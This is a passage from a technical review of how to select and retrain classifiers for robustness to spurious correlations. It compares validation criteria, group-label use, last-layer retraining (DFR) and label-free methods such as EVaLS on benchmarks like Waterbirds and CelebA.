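Automatically inferred group labels can also spoil selection when they are based on the right attribute. In one experiment, the label was whether a face was smiling and the spurious attribute was the opacity of a watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 images to one minority group, but only a fifth of them belonged there. RR-ClArC, a method that penalises a network's sensitivity to the spurious attribute, reached a group-balanced test accuracy of 68.7% with the true group labels and 57.0% with the inferred ones. Among the 20 candidates with the highest validation scores under the inferred labels, one would have done about as well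 as the model chosen with true labels. Training with the inferred labels had produced a good model, but the researchers chose a worse one because validation images were mislabelled.

### High worst-group accuracy with low precision

Worst-group accuracy does not measure precision, which is how often a model is right when it predicts a particular label. Across their trained models, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative linear correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision on representative datasets. Group-balanced accuracy rose with worst-group accuracy.

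The CelebA validation set shows how this can happen. It has 182 blond men and 8,276 non-blond men. Take two invented models:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men labelled blond | 91 (50%) | 164 (90%) |
| Non-blond men labelled blond | 83 (1%) | 662 (8%) |
| Lower accuracy of the two groups | 50% | 90% |
| Precision for "blond" among men, actual proportions | 52% | 20% |
| Precision for "blond" among men, equal groups | 98% | 92% |

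Model H is much better by worst-group accuracy, but four out of five men it labels blond are not blond. There are so many non-blond men that even a small error rate among them produces more mistakes than there are blond men in the set. Computing precision on a group-balanced set would hide this, because balancing removes most of the non-blond men. To estimate precision in deployment, the developer has to weight the groups by their expected shares there.

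Part of the trade-off probably comes from the decision threshold. A model that applies the rare label more readily will find more true cases and raise more false alarms, even if it is no better at telling the classes apart.

Low precision matters most when a false positive leads to a harmful action, such as an unnecessary biopsy or the wrongful removal of a comment. It matters less when a false alarm does little harm and a missed case is dangerous. Yang and colleagues cite medical diagnosis as an application where high worst-group accuracy with low precision would be alarming. A developer in that position could set a minimum precision at the deployment proportions, then choose the model with the best worst-group accuracy among those that meet it.

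### Saturation of the balanced score

Balanced validation scores can also saturate. Strong pretrained networks with a retrained last layer have reached about 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. At that level, a model misclassifies about four of the 133 waterbirds on land in the official validation split, and one more mistake lowers its score by 0.75 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, a developer would need about 1,950 images in that group to separate a model at 97% from one at 98% by two standard errors.

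Published results for ResNet-50, a weaker network, are also close together. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* lists four methods between 88.7% and 91.2% on Waterbirds. The test set contains about 640 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy near 90% on that group has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The 0.2-point variation that the paper reports for its top result covers only differences between training runs and excludes the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which all the runs share.

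The ceiling depends on the models as well as the dataset. *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) trained small classifiers on frozen image features that represent each picture as a handful of segments. A vision-language model ranks the segments by relevance to the task. During training, the method keeps the most relevant segment and swaps the others with segments from other images. With these features, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.1% for standard training and 63.1% for the new method, both far from saturation.

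Label errors in CelebA may lower the maximum accuracy a model can reach. Delzer and Bender point out that the dataset's attribute labels are known to be inconsistent and sometimes wrong. A model chosen for the last few points of accuracy may therefore be reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

### Do the benchmarks measure the same thing?

A group can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that worst-group accuracy is then a poor measure of how well a method deals with spurious correlations. They propose three tests for a benchmark: an ERM model should do much better on some groups than on others, different methods should get different worst-group accuracies, and the ranking of methods should be close to their ranking on similar benchmarks.

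To decide which benchmarks are similar, they train the same network with ordinary ERM and with group reweighting. They then calculate

K = log [P(labels of the worst test group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst test group | ERM model)]

A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot on the worst group. When the researchers strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, K rose as intended.

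The table's second and third columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others declines as the gap between their K values grows, so a higher value is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
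| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which tests whether classifiers rely on image backgrounds, fails all three tests. MultiNLI fails the last one. Group labels can still help on MultiNLI despite its negative K, since group DRO beat ERM by 10.4 points there in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues. K compares likelihoods, which penalise confident mistakes heavily, so it can fall even when accuracy rises.

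In results that Bell and colleagues took from Yang and colleagues, deep feature reweighting (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs with 60 classes of object in six kinds of setting. DFR refits a network's last layer on balanced data. Bell and colleagues rule out saturation as the cause of the disagreement, because methods' scores vary about as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds.

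Small groups may be part of the explanation. NICO++ has 360 combinations of class and setting and 17,483 test images, an average of about 49 per combination, and some have far fewer. In one set of results from Yang and colleagues, two methods have a worst-group accuracy of exactly 33.3% in every run and another has exactly 25.0%, as one would expect if the worst group contained only a few images.

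The reversal also depends on which labels the methods could use. When Yang and colleagues withheld group labels from both training and validation, DFR had the highest average on both benchmarks, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. A developer who chooses a method from a published ranking should therefore check that the ranked methods had access to the same labels as the developer does, and that the benchmark has a similar kind of shortcut to the developer's data.

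### Is tuning with group labels a form of cheating?

Many methods, such as JTT, need no group labels for training but use them for tuning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, JTT tuned this way reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. When Yang and colleagues used no group labels at any stage, JTT reached 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, where ERM did better at 57.6%. The two studies searched different hyperparameters, so model selection does not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer who read only that JTT trains without group labels could expect far too much of it.

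Some researchers would call such tuning oracle selection. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that if the aim is to generalise to unseen data, using labelled test-domain data to choose a model leaks information. They discuss entirely new domains, but their argument also applies to the official Waterbirds validation split, whose backgrounds are balanced like those of the test set. Choosing a model on that split uses labelled data from almost the same distribution as the test set, and developers would not have such data if they did not know about the shortcut.

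Yu and colleagues also measured how much leakage from the test domains raises accuracy. On three NICO++ domains, in-distribution selection gave a mean accuracy of 74.28%, and tuning separately on each test domain raised it to 75.54%. More than half of that gain remained when a single choice had to serve all three domains. Across four sets of domains, separate tuning added between 0.07 and 1.26 points, far less than JTT gains from group labels. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on several domains, because tailoring the choice to one of them then helps less. They add that some leakage remains even under a strict selection rule, because researchers can use earlier test results to decide which hyperparameters to search.

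There is also a good case for allowing group labels. A developer who wants high accuracy on waterbirds on land already knows that the background matters, and can label a few hundred images to check it. Because these images are separate from the test set, the final score is still a valid estimate for the named groups. If every method in a comparison uses the same labelled validation set, none has an advantage in selection, and the comparison shows which method works best for a developer with a small group-labelled set. The comparison becomes misleading when authors describe a method as free of group labels without mentioning that they used such labels for tuning, or when they tune the baseline less carefully.

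The size of a reported improvement also depends on the baseline. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* compares its worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds with 69.1% for ERM, a figure taken from Yang and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with the same type of network by tuning ERM on worst-group accuracy. Against that baseline, the improvement is about 6 points instead of 22.

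Group information can also enter a comparison indirectly. Delzer and Bender found that Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which they describe as needing no group labels, was the most consistent method in their study. CFKD alters training images until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a network trained on data with equal numbers from every group. The network is a reasonable substitute for an expert who is not fooled by the shortcut, but the other methods had no access to that balanced data, so the result depends on having such a teacher.

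Feng and colleagues selected hyperparameters for every method they compared by the same rule, the sum of class-balanced accuracy and macro F1 (a mean over classes of a score that combines precision and recall), averaged over three seeds. Neither measure requires group labels. Using one rule is fairer than mixing results from papers with different rules, but they too used the official Waterbirds split, so group labels still influenced the choice there. Their own method had no extra hyperparameters to tune in its default form, while JTT had 36 combinations.

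Anyone who has a validation set with group labels can also train on part of it. A method that uses the labels only for tuning should therefore have to beat a simple method that trains on part of the same set.

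## Is balanced data better spent on choosing a model or on retraining it?

A developer with dozens of labelled examples from each minority group will usually gain more by refitting the network's last layer on them than by using them only to choose between finished models. On three of the standard benchmarks, refitting gives worst-group accuracy 7 to 9 points higher. With fewer than about ten such examples, choosing between models is safer. In-distribution accuracy is a fairly good guide to which network is worth refitting, though a poor guide to which classifier to deploy.

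### Deep feature reweighting

Most layers of an image classifier form a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of numbers e(x), called an embedding (2,048 numbers for ResNet-50). The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one number depends on the bird and another on the background, and each is +1 for water and −1 for land. For a waterbird on land, weights of 1 and 1.5 give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the network predicts "landbird". Weights of 1 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, so it correctly predicts "waterbird" from the same features.

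Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changes only these weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The steps are:

1. Train a network by ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
3. Compute the embeddings of a held-out set that has group labels.
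4. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. The official Waterbirds validation split yields 4 × 133 = 532 images.
5. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit a logistic regression as the new last layer. With y_i = +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, the weights w and the constant b minimise (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·e_i + b))) + λ Σ |w_j|.
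6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on ten random balanced subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

Averaging several fits uses majority examples that any single subset leaves out. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 85% with one fit and 88.6% with the average of three.

The term with λ is an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty matters because there are about four times as many features as images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. To choose λ, Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set in half, fitted the last layer on one half with each of seven penalty strengths, and kept the strength with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted the last layer with that strength on the whole validation set.

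DFR can work only if the frozen features already describe the bird. To check this, the researchers trained a network on data with a 95% correlation between bird and background, then tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7% on these images, compared with 73.8% on ordinary test images. The network's output for an image was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

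### Which differences between models survive retraining?

If the last layer is the main problem, methods that train the whole network for robustness may be doing little more than fixing that layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was as follows:

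| Training method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

The researchers used worst-group validation accuracy to choose Group DRO's hyperparameters and to decide when to stop training it, but they did not tune ERM for worst-group accuracy. Across their six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points after retraining.

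Retraining also removes much of the need to pick the right checkpoint. The final checkpoints of most group DRO runs did badly before retraining, but DFR brought many of them close to the early-stopped ones. Hyperparameters matter less too. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with eight hyperparameter settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining but only from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards.

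Retraining can also change how the models rank. The setting that scored 76.5% before retraining reached 89.5%, while one that started at 73.5% reached 93.1%. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that training without weight decay gave the worst result of any weight-decay setting before retraining and the best afterwards. A developer who plans to retrain should therefore compare candidates after retraining them.

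*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a selection rule on this idea. Its method trains a network without group labels, refits the last layer of every saved checkpoint, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy after refitting. In one controlled comparison, two versions of the training method scored 78.9% and 69.0% before refitting but 90.3% and 90.6% after it, so the initial 10-point lead did not predict which version would make the better final classifier.

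### In-distribution accuracy as a guide to features

Izmailov and colleagues then trained models with different architectures, pretraining data and pretraining methods. They trained 78 on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 on FMOW, a collection of satellite images grouped by world region. For each model, they compared in-distribution accuracy with worst-group accuracy before and after DFR.

Before retraining, in-distribution accuracy did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on the two standard benchmarks. Many of the Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy near 20% whatever their in-distribution accuracy. After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose roughly linearly with in-distribution accuracy on all three datasets. On CelebA, the model with the best worst-group accuracy before retraining was a ResNet-101, at 51%. Its in-distribution accuracy was 95.45%, compared with 96.2% for ConvNeXt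 XLarge, a larger and more modern network. After retraining, the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy.

This qualifies the case against in-distribution validation. A finished classifier's score depends on both the quality of its features and the weight it gives to the shortcut. Retraining the last layer resets that weight, so feature quality matters more, and better features tend to raise accuracy on both common and rare cases. A developer without group labels for every candidate could choose a feature extractor by ordinary validation accuracy and save the balanced data for retraining its last layer.

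In-distribution accuracy is a coarse guide to accuracy after retraining. Among Kirichenko and colleagues' eight settings for the same ResNet-50, two had an in-distribution accuracy of 98.0% but reached 89.5% and 93.1% after retraining. Sampling error also makes the guide less precise, especially when the validation set is small. An accuracy of 96% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points on the 19,867 CelebA validation images, but about 0.6 points on 1,199 images.

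The trend on Waterbirds may come more from pretraining than from training on the benchmark. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% with only a new last layer, compared with 92.9% when it was also trained on Waterbirds. For ConvNeXt Large, training on Waterbirds raised the result only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Its pretraining data, ImageNet-22k, has classes for many of the same bird species.

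The linear trend also failed for 40 models on a fourth dataset, where the task is to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The spurious attribute is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. DFR often failed to improve these models, perhaps because their last layers already weighted the features well.

### Where ERM features fall short

Yang and colleagues tested how much good ERM features help by balancing the data used to train either the feature extractor or the last layer. They sorted their datasets by the dominant type of shift. In attribute imbalance, some attribute values are rare but need not be tied to a label. In attribute generalisation, some values are absent from training. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points.

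| Type of shift | Balanced feature training | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM features suffice only for some shifts. Neither kind of balancing helped with attribute generalisation. The zero gain for attribute imbalance is harder to interpret because their benchmark withholds group labels by default. "Balanced" then means balanced by class, which does not correct the imbalance when an attribute is rare in every class. They count MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, yet Kirichenko and colleagues raised its worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% by retraining on balanced groups.

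In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that DFR could improve worst-group accuracy on realistic medical images, but the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### The same labels, used two ways

Choosing a model requires several trained candidates, at least one of which already does well on the minority groups. Retraining needs only one network whose features contain the right information, but it uses the labelled examples to estimate many weights rather than just pick one model.

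No study in this literature compares choosing a model with retraining it using the same labels and keeping everything else the same. The closest comparison is between two papers that used the same benchmarks and similar networks. Idrissi and colleagues used validation group labels to choose among ERM models trained with 50 hyperparameter settings. Kirichenko and colleagues used them to retrain the last layer of an ERM model and set its regularisation penalty.

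| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM, no use of group labels | ERM, selected with group labels | ERM, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 85.5% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 79.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 67.6% | 74.7% |

Retraining scores 7.4, 8.6 and 7.1 points higher and avoids the long search, but it somewhat reduces accuracy on common cases. With groups weighted by their training proportions, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, but only from 82.8% to 82.1% on MultiNLI.

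Part of retraining's advantage comes from having more training data. LaBonte and colleagues added half the validation set to the training set of an ordinary ERM model, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.4% to 81.6%. Their version of DFR reached 92.4% with the same images, so the extra data gave ERM nearly half of DFR's improvement. On CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set, the extra data raised ERM's worst-group accuracy only from 44.1% to 44.5%, while DFR reached 87.0%.

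*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports that refitting a model's last layer on held-out data clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The experiments varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for each set, while keeping the amount of data constant. The paper revises the interpretation of an earlier result that LaBonte and colleagues called a "free lunch". They had raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 60.2% to 80.7% by holding back 5% of the training data and refitting the last layer on it, with classes balanced but not groups.

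Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains on CelebA and CivilComments largely to a weak baseline, because the original ERM models used a form of class balancing that harms ERM on those datasets. The benefit of retraining therefore comes mainly from the balance of the held-out data. MultiNLI is a partial exception, since its worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

### When minority examples are very scarce

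LaBonte and colleagues also measured how well retraining works with fewer minority examples, by starting from a balanced set and replacing minority examples with majority examples of the same class. The Waterbirds counts below are inferred from their description of this procedure.

| Minority examples kept | CelebA: blond men | CelebA: worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds: images per minority group | Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy |
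|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92 | 88.7% | about 33 | 90.4% |
| 50% | 46 | 83.7% | about 17 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 23 | 78.2% | about 8 | 73.6% |
| 12.5% | about 12 | 72.0% | about 4 | 63.1% |

With eight images per minority group, retraining on Waterbirds did about as well as leaving the ERM model alone (72.4%), and with four it made the model worse. As these sets lost minority examples they also became less balanced, so the decline has two causes. Model selection seems less affected by a shortage of minority examples. About 13 waterbirds on land were enough to tune JTT, though seven were too few.

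A more direct test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) adjusts the last layer using up to 500 held-out examples. Its best version uses examples on which the final model and an earlier checkpoint make different predictions. SELF needs group labels only to choose its settings, whereas DFR uses them for retraining. When LaBonte and colleagues reduced the number of group labels available to each method, SELF kept more of its performance when very few remained. With all the labels, DFR was about 3 points ahead on CelebA and CivilComments and level with SELF on the other two datasets.

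This doesn't prove that a tiny validation set selects well. At the lowest level, with 1% of the labels, SELF had six Waterbirds images to choose among 27 combinations of settings. Six images in four groups are hardly enough to rank 27 candidates, so most of them were probably good. SELF also learned from the labels of other held-out examples, so the comparison is between two methods as well as two uses of group labels.

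### Dividing the labelled data

A developer who uses balanced data both to retrain and to select a model must test each classifier on examples that were not used to fit it. With 2,048 features and 532 images, an unpenalised last layer can usually separate the two classes perfectly, whatever the labels. Every feature extractor could then score 100% on those images, leaving no way to choose between them by score. A strong penalty reduces this problem but does not remove it.

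Wang and colleagues run this risk. They choose each penalty by five-fold cross-validation, but then refit the last layer on the whole validation set and rank the checkpoints by worst-group accuracy on that same set. Their test results are still valid because the test images are separate, but the ranking may favour checkpoints whose features are easiest to overfit. Their method reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, at most a point more than Kirichenko and colleagues got from a single ERM network.

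Reusing the original training data causes a related problem. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced part of CelebA's training set and got 80.7%. Refitting on the validation set gave 88.3%, even though the training set has more than seven times as many blond men. The feature extractor had already fitted the training images, so their embeddings no longer resembled those of new images. When the researchers removed the blond men from the extractor's training data and used them only to refit the last layer, the result rose to 89.0%.

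The simplest safe arrangement is a fixed split. LaBonte and colleagues use half the validation set for retraining and half for selection. The drawback is that each half contains fewer minority examples. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* also uses part of the validation set to correct a trained model, and reports better robustness on Waterbirds when that part is larger.

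Cross-validation lets the developer use every balanced example for both retraining and model selection. The developer divides the data into five parts, fits the last layer on four, and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. The developer can then use worst-group accuracy on the held-out predictions to choose both the penalty and the feature extractor, and refit the last layer on all five parts. With 133 waterbirds on land, each fit would use about 106 of them and the final ranking would use all 133. Each extractor needs only five small logistic regressions per penalty, which take far less computation than training another network.

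## Can models be selected well without group labels?

A developer without group labels can still select models much better than by using average accuracy. Class labels often help, and so do group labels inferred from a trained model's mistakes. In favourable cases, selecting with these substitutes gives worst-group accuracy only 1 or 2 points lower than selecting with true group labels. But the substitutes rely on assumptions about the shortcut, and several reported successes on Waterbirds are partly due to the group labels used to build its validation split.

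### Worst-class accuracy as a stopping rule

Worst-class accuracy is the simplest substitute because it needs only the labels the developer already has. Yang and colleagues tested it on six of the 12 datasets in their benchmark. They used each of six validation criteria to choose a checkpoint from every training run, across many methods. They then compared each choice with an oracle's, which is the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows the loss in worst-group test accuracy relative to the oracle, in points.

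| Criterion | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Worst-class F1 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
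| AUROC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are collections of chest X-rays, with groups based on race and gender. MIMICNotes contains hospital notes from which a model predicts whether the patient will die. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

The 15-point loss from selecting by overall accuracy is close to the 16.5-point average that Idrissi and colleagues found across their seven methods. Selecting by AUROC works better, but still poorly. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a model can score highly and still use a decision threshold that misses most of the rare class. The F1 score increases with precision, which tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises.

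The runs behind these averages differed widely. On CelebA, the loss for worst-class accuracy has a mean of 5.0 points and a standard deviation of 6.3.

The table covers only the choice of checkpoint. Yang and colleagues also compared full model selection, including the choice of hyperparameters, with and without group labels in the validation set. When they selected by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on the test set fell by less than 2 points on average.

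### When a class can stand in for a group

A minority group affects the accuracy of its class more than it affects overall accuracy, especially if the class is small. In the CelebA validation set, for example, blond men make up 0.9% of all images but 6.0% of the images of blond people.

A weight of 6% is still low, so the larger share cannot be the main reason that worst-class accuracy works. A more likely reason is that the accuracies of groups within a rare class tend to rise and fall together. A model trained on few examples of a class will predict that class too rarely, which lowers accuracy on every group in it, including the worst one. Worst-class accuracy therefore falls too, even if the minority group itself barely affects the score.

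Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a validation set has X-rays of 900 healthy patients, 60 ill women and 40 ill men. Model J correctly classifies 98% of the healthy patients of each sex, but only 42 of the ill women and 20 of the ill men. Model K correctly classifies 93% of the healthy patients, 51 of the ill women and 32 of the ill men.

In the second case, there are 500 cats and 500 dogs. In each class, 475 photographs have the usual background and 25 have the other one. Model L correctly classifies 470 of the 475 and 10 of the 25 in each class. Model M correctly classifies 451 of the 475 and 21 of the 25.

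| Data | Model | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | J | 94.4% | 62.0% | 50% |
| X-rays | K | 92.0% | 83.0% | 80% |
| Cats and dogs | L | 96.0% | 96.0% | 40% |
| Cats and dogs | M | 94.4% | 94.4% | 84% |

On the X-rays, selecting models by worst-class accuracy avoids the error that results from selecting by average accuracy, but on the cats and dogs it leads to the same error. The cat and dog classes are the same size and the shortcut works equally well for both, so the worst-class accuracy of a model that uses the shortcut equals its average accuracy.

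The coloured digits of Chen and colleagues are an example of the second case. The two labels are almost equally common, and colour predicts each 90% of the time. The standard model scored 90.2% on in-distribution validation data and 50.6% on the test set, and its worst-class accuracy on the validation data would therefore have been nearly as high as its overall accuracy there.

None of the six datasets in the table is a severe test of this case. MetaShift is the only one that Yang and colleagues classify as having a spurious correlation but no class or attribute imbalance, and its smallest group still makes up 8.6% of the training data. Selecting by overall accuracy lost only 1.9 points there, so selecting by worst-class accuracy had little room to do better. CelebA combines a shortcut with a rare class, and selecting by worst-class accuracy lost more there than on any other dataset. A developer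 with evenly sized classes and a strong shortcut therefore can't count on losing only 1.8 points.

### Crossing the labels with a biased classifier

A developer who does not know the spurious attribute can try to train a classifier that relies on it. If the classifier relies mostly on the background, for example, its prediction for a bird image roughly indicates the background. Tsirigotis and colleagues combine this prediction with the true label to form substitute groups.

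They first train a feature extractor on the training images without labels, using self-supervised learning (in this case, the network learns to recognise altered copies of the same image). They freeze the extractor and fit a linear classifier on top of it with the ordinary labels. This classifier, h, is the biased one. With K classes, its predictions and the true labels divide the validation set into K² cells. If S(y, z) is the set of validation examples with true label y and biased prediction z, the score of a candidate model f is

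Score(f) = (1/K²) Σ_y Σ_z [share of S(y, z) that f classifies correctly]

The alternative is to take the lowest accuracy over the cells, which they did for Waterbirds and CelebA.

In an invented example, we choose between two models using a validation set of 770 landbirds and 230 waterbirds. Model N relies heavily on the background, and model P relies more on the bird.

| True label | Biased prediction | Images | Model N correct | Model P correct |
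|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Landbird | 740 | 735 (99.3%) | 722 (97.6%) |
| Landbird | Waterbird | 30 | 12 (40.0%) | 24 (80.0%) |
| Waterbird | Landbird | 20 | 6 (30.0%) | 14 (70.0%) |
| Waterbird | Waterbird | 210 | 208 (99.0%) | 200 (95.2%) |
| Average accuracy | | 1,000 | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Worst-class accuracy | | | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Mean over cells | | | 67.1% | 85.7% |
| Lowest cell | | | 30.0% | 70.0% |

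Average accuracy slightly favours N and worst-class accuracy does not distinguish the two models, but both cell scores clearly favour P. Noise is again a problem because the cells are small. An accuracy of 70% measured on 20 images has a standard error of about 10 points.

The biased classifier must mislabel the images that are exceptions to its bias. If it labelled every validation image correctly, the two middle cells would be empty and the score would reduce to class-balanced accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues warn that this can happen with an ordinary network trained end to end, because it may fit the training set completely. A linear classifier on frozen features is less able to memorise the exceptions.

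They tested this on corrupted CIFAR-10, where each class of object usually appears with one type of image corruption and 1% of the training images break the pattern. Across a hyperparameter search, the correlation between the validation score and group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89) with the self-supervised biased classifier and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) with the end-to-end one. The intervals overlap, so the self-supervised classifier's advantage is likely but not certain. With either classifier, the score predicted test accuracy fairly well without any group labels.

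Tsirigotis and colleagues also proposed a training method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), which uses the same biased classifier to correct for the shortcut. Selected by its lowest cell, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. A related method that tuned with true group labels reached 90.5% and 88.1%. The methods also differ in training, so the gaps of 4.4 and 1.6 points are not due only to selecting without group labels.

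The researchers used the same score to choose how long to train the biased classifier. A developer who does this should compare the final candidates using one fixed biased classifier, because scores based on different cells are not comparable.

### Selecting by the worst inferred environment

Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling (EVaLS) provides a cleaner test of selection without group labels. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, ran the same training method with two selection rules, one of which uses group labels. EVaLS has four steps:

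1. Train a network by ERM. Split the validation set at random into one part for retraining and another for selection.
2. Use the network's outputs to divide the selection part into two environments, meaning subsets in which the shortcut works to different degrees. Divide each environment by label, which gives four sets for a two-class task.
3. For each candidate value of k, take the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss from each class of the retraining part. Refit the last layer on them.
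4. Compute each refitted model's accuracy on every set from step 2, and keep the model whose lowest accuracy is highest.

The third step mixes likely minority examples, which tend to have high losses, with likely majority ones. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that some pair of cutoffs on the high and low ends selects equal numbers of examples from both groups if the network's outputs for each group follow a normal distribution and meet certain other conditions. The proof does not give the cutoffs, so the developer has to choose k by validation.

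The second step uses an earlier algorithm, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). If all of the network's outputs are multiplied by a number w, which starts at 1, raising w makes every prediction more confident. This lowers the loss on examples the network gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong. EIIL looks for the division of the data that makes the loss within an environment as sensitive as possible to w. It therefore tends to put examples that fit the network's shortcut in one environment and those that contradict it in the other.

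The table compares selection by the worst environment with selection by true worst-group accuracy. It gives mean worst-group test accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4% (2.3) | 47.4% (2.3) | 18.7% (2.0) |
| EVaLS, selected with group labels | 89.4% (0.3) | 84.6% (1.6) | 83.5% (1.7) |
| EVaLS, selected by worst environment | 88.4% (3.1) | 85.3% (0.4) | 82.1% (0.9) |

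Selecting models without group labels lowered the score by 1.0 point on Waterbirds and 1.4 on UrbanCars, and raised it by 0.7 on CelebA. All three differences are within the variation between runs. However, the results on Waterbirds varied about ten times as much without group labels, so a single run could be noticeably worse.

The inferred environments did not have to match the true groups closely. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how much the minority group's share of its class differed between the two environments. The difference was about 50 percentage points for waterbirds but only 14 for blond people in CelebA. Selection may have worked on CelebA partly because the candidates were already good. Every candidate's last layer had been refitted on a mixture of high-loss and low-loss examples, so even a poor choice of k might have beaten ERM easily.

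In the rarer class of CivilComments, the two environments differed in composition by only 0.8 points, and in two classes of MultiNLI by 1.1 and 1.9 points. When the environments are almost identical, accuracy on the worse one would be a poor guide to accuracy on the worst group. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat these datasets as outside the method's scope and suggest that the attributes there predict the label too weakly to show up in the network's outputs.

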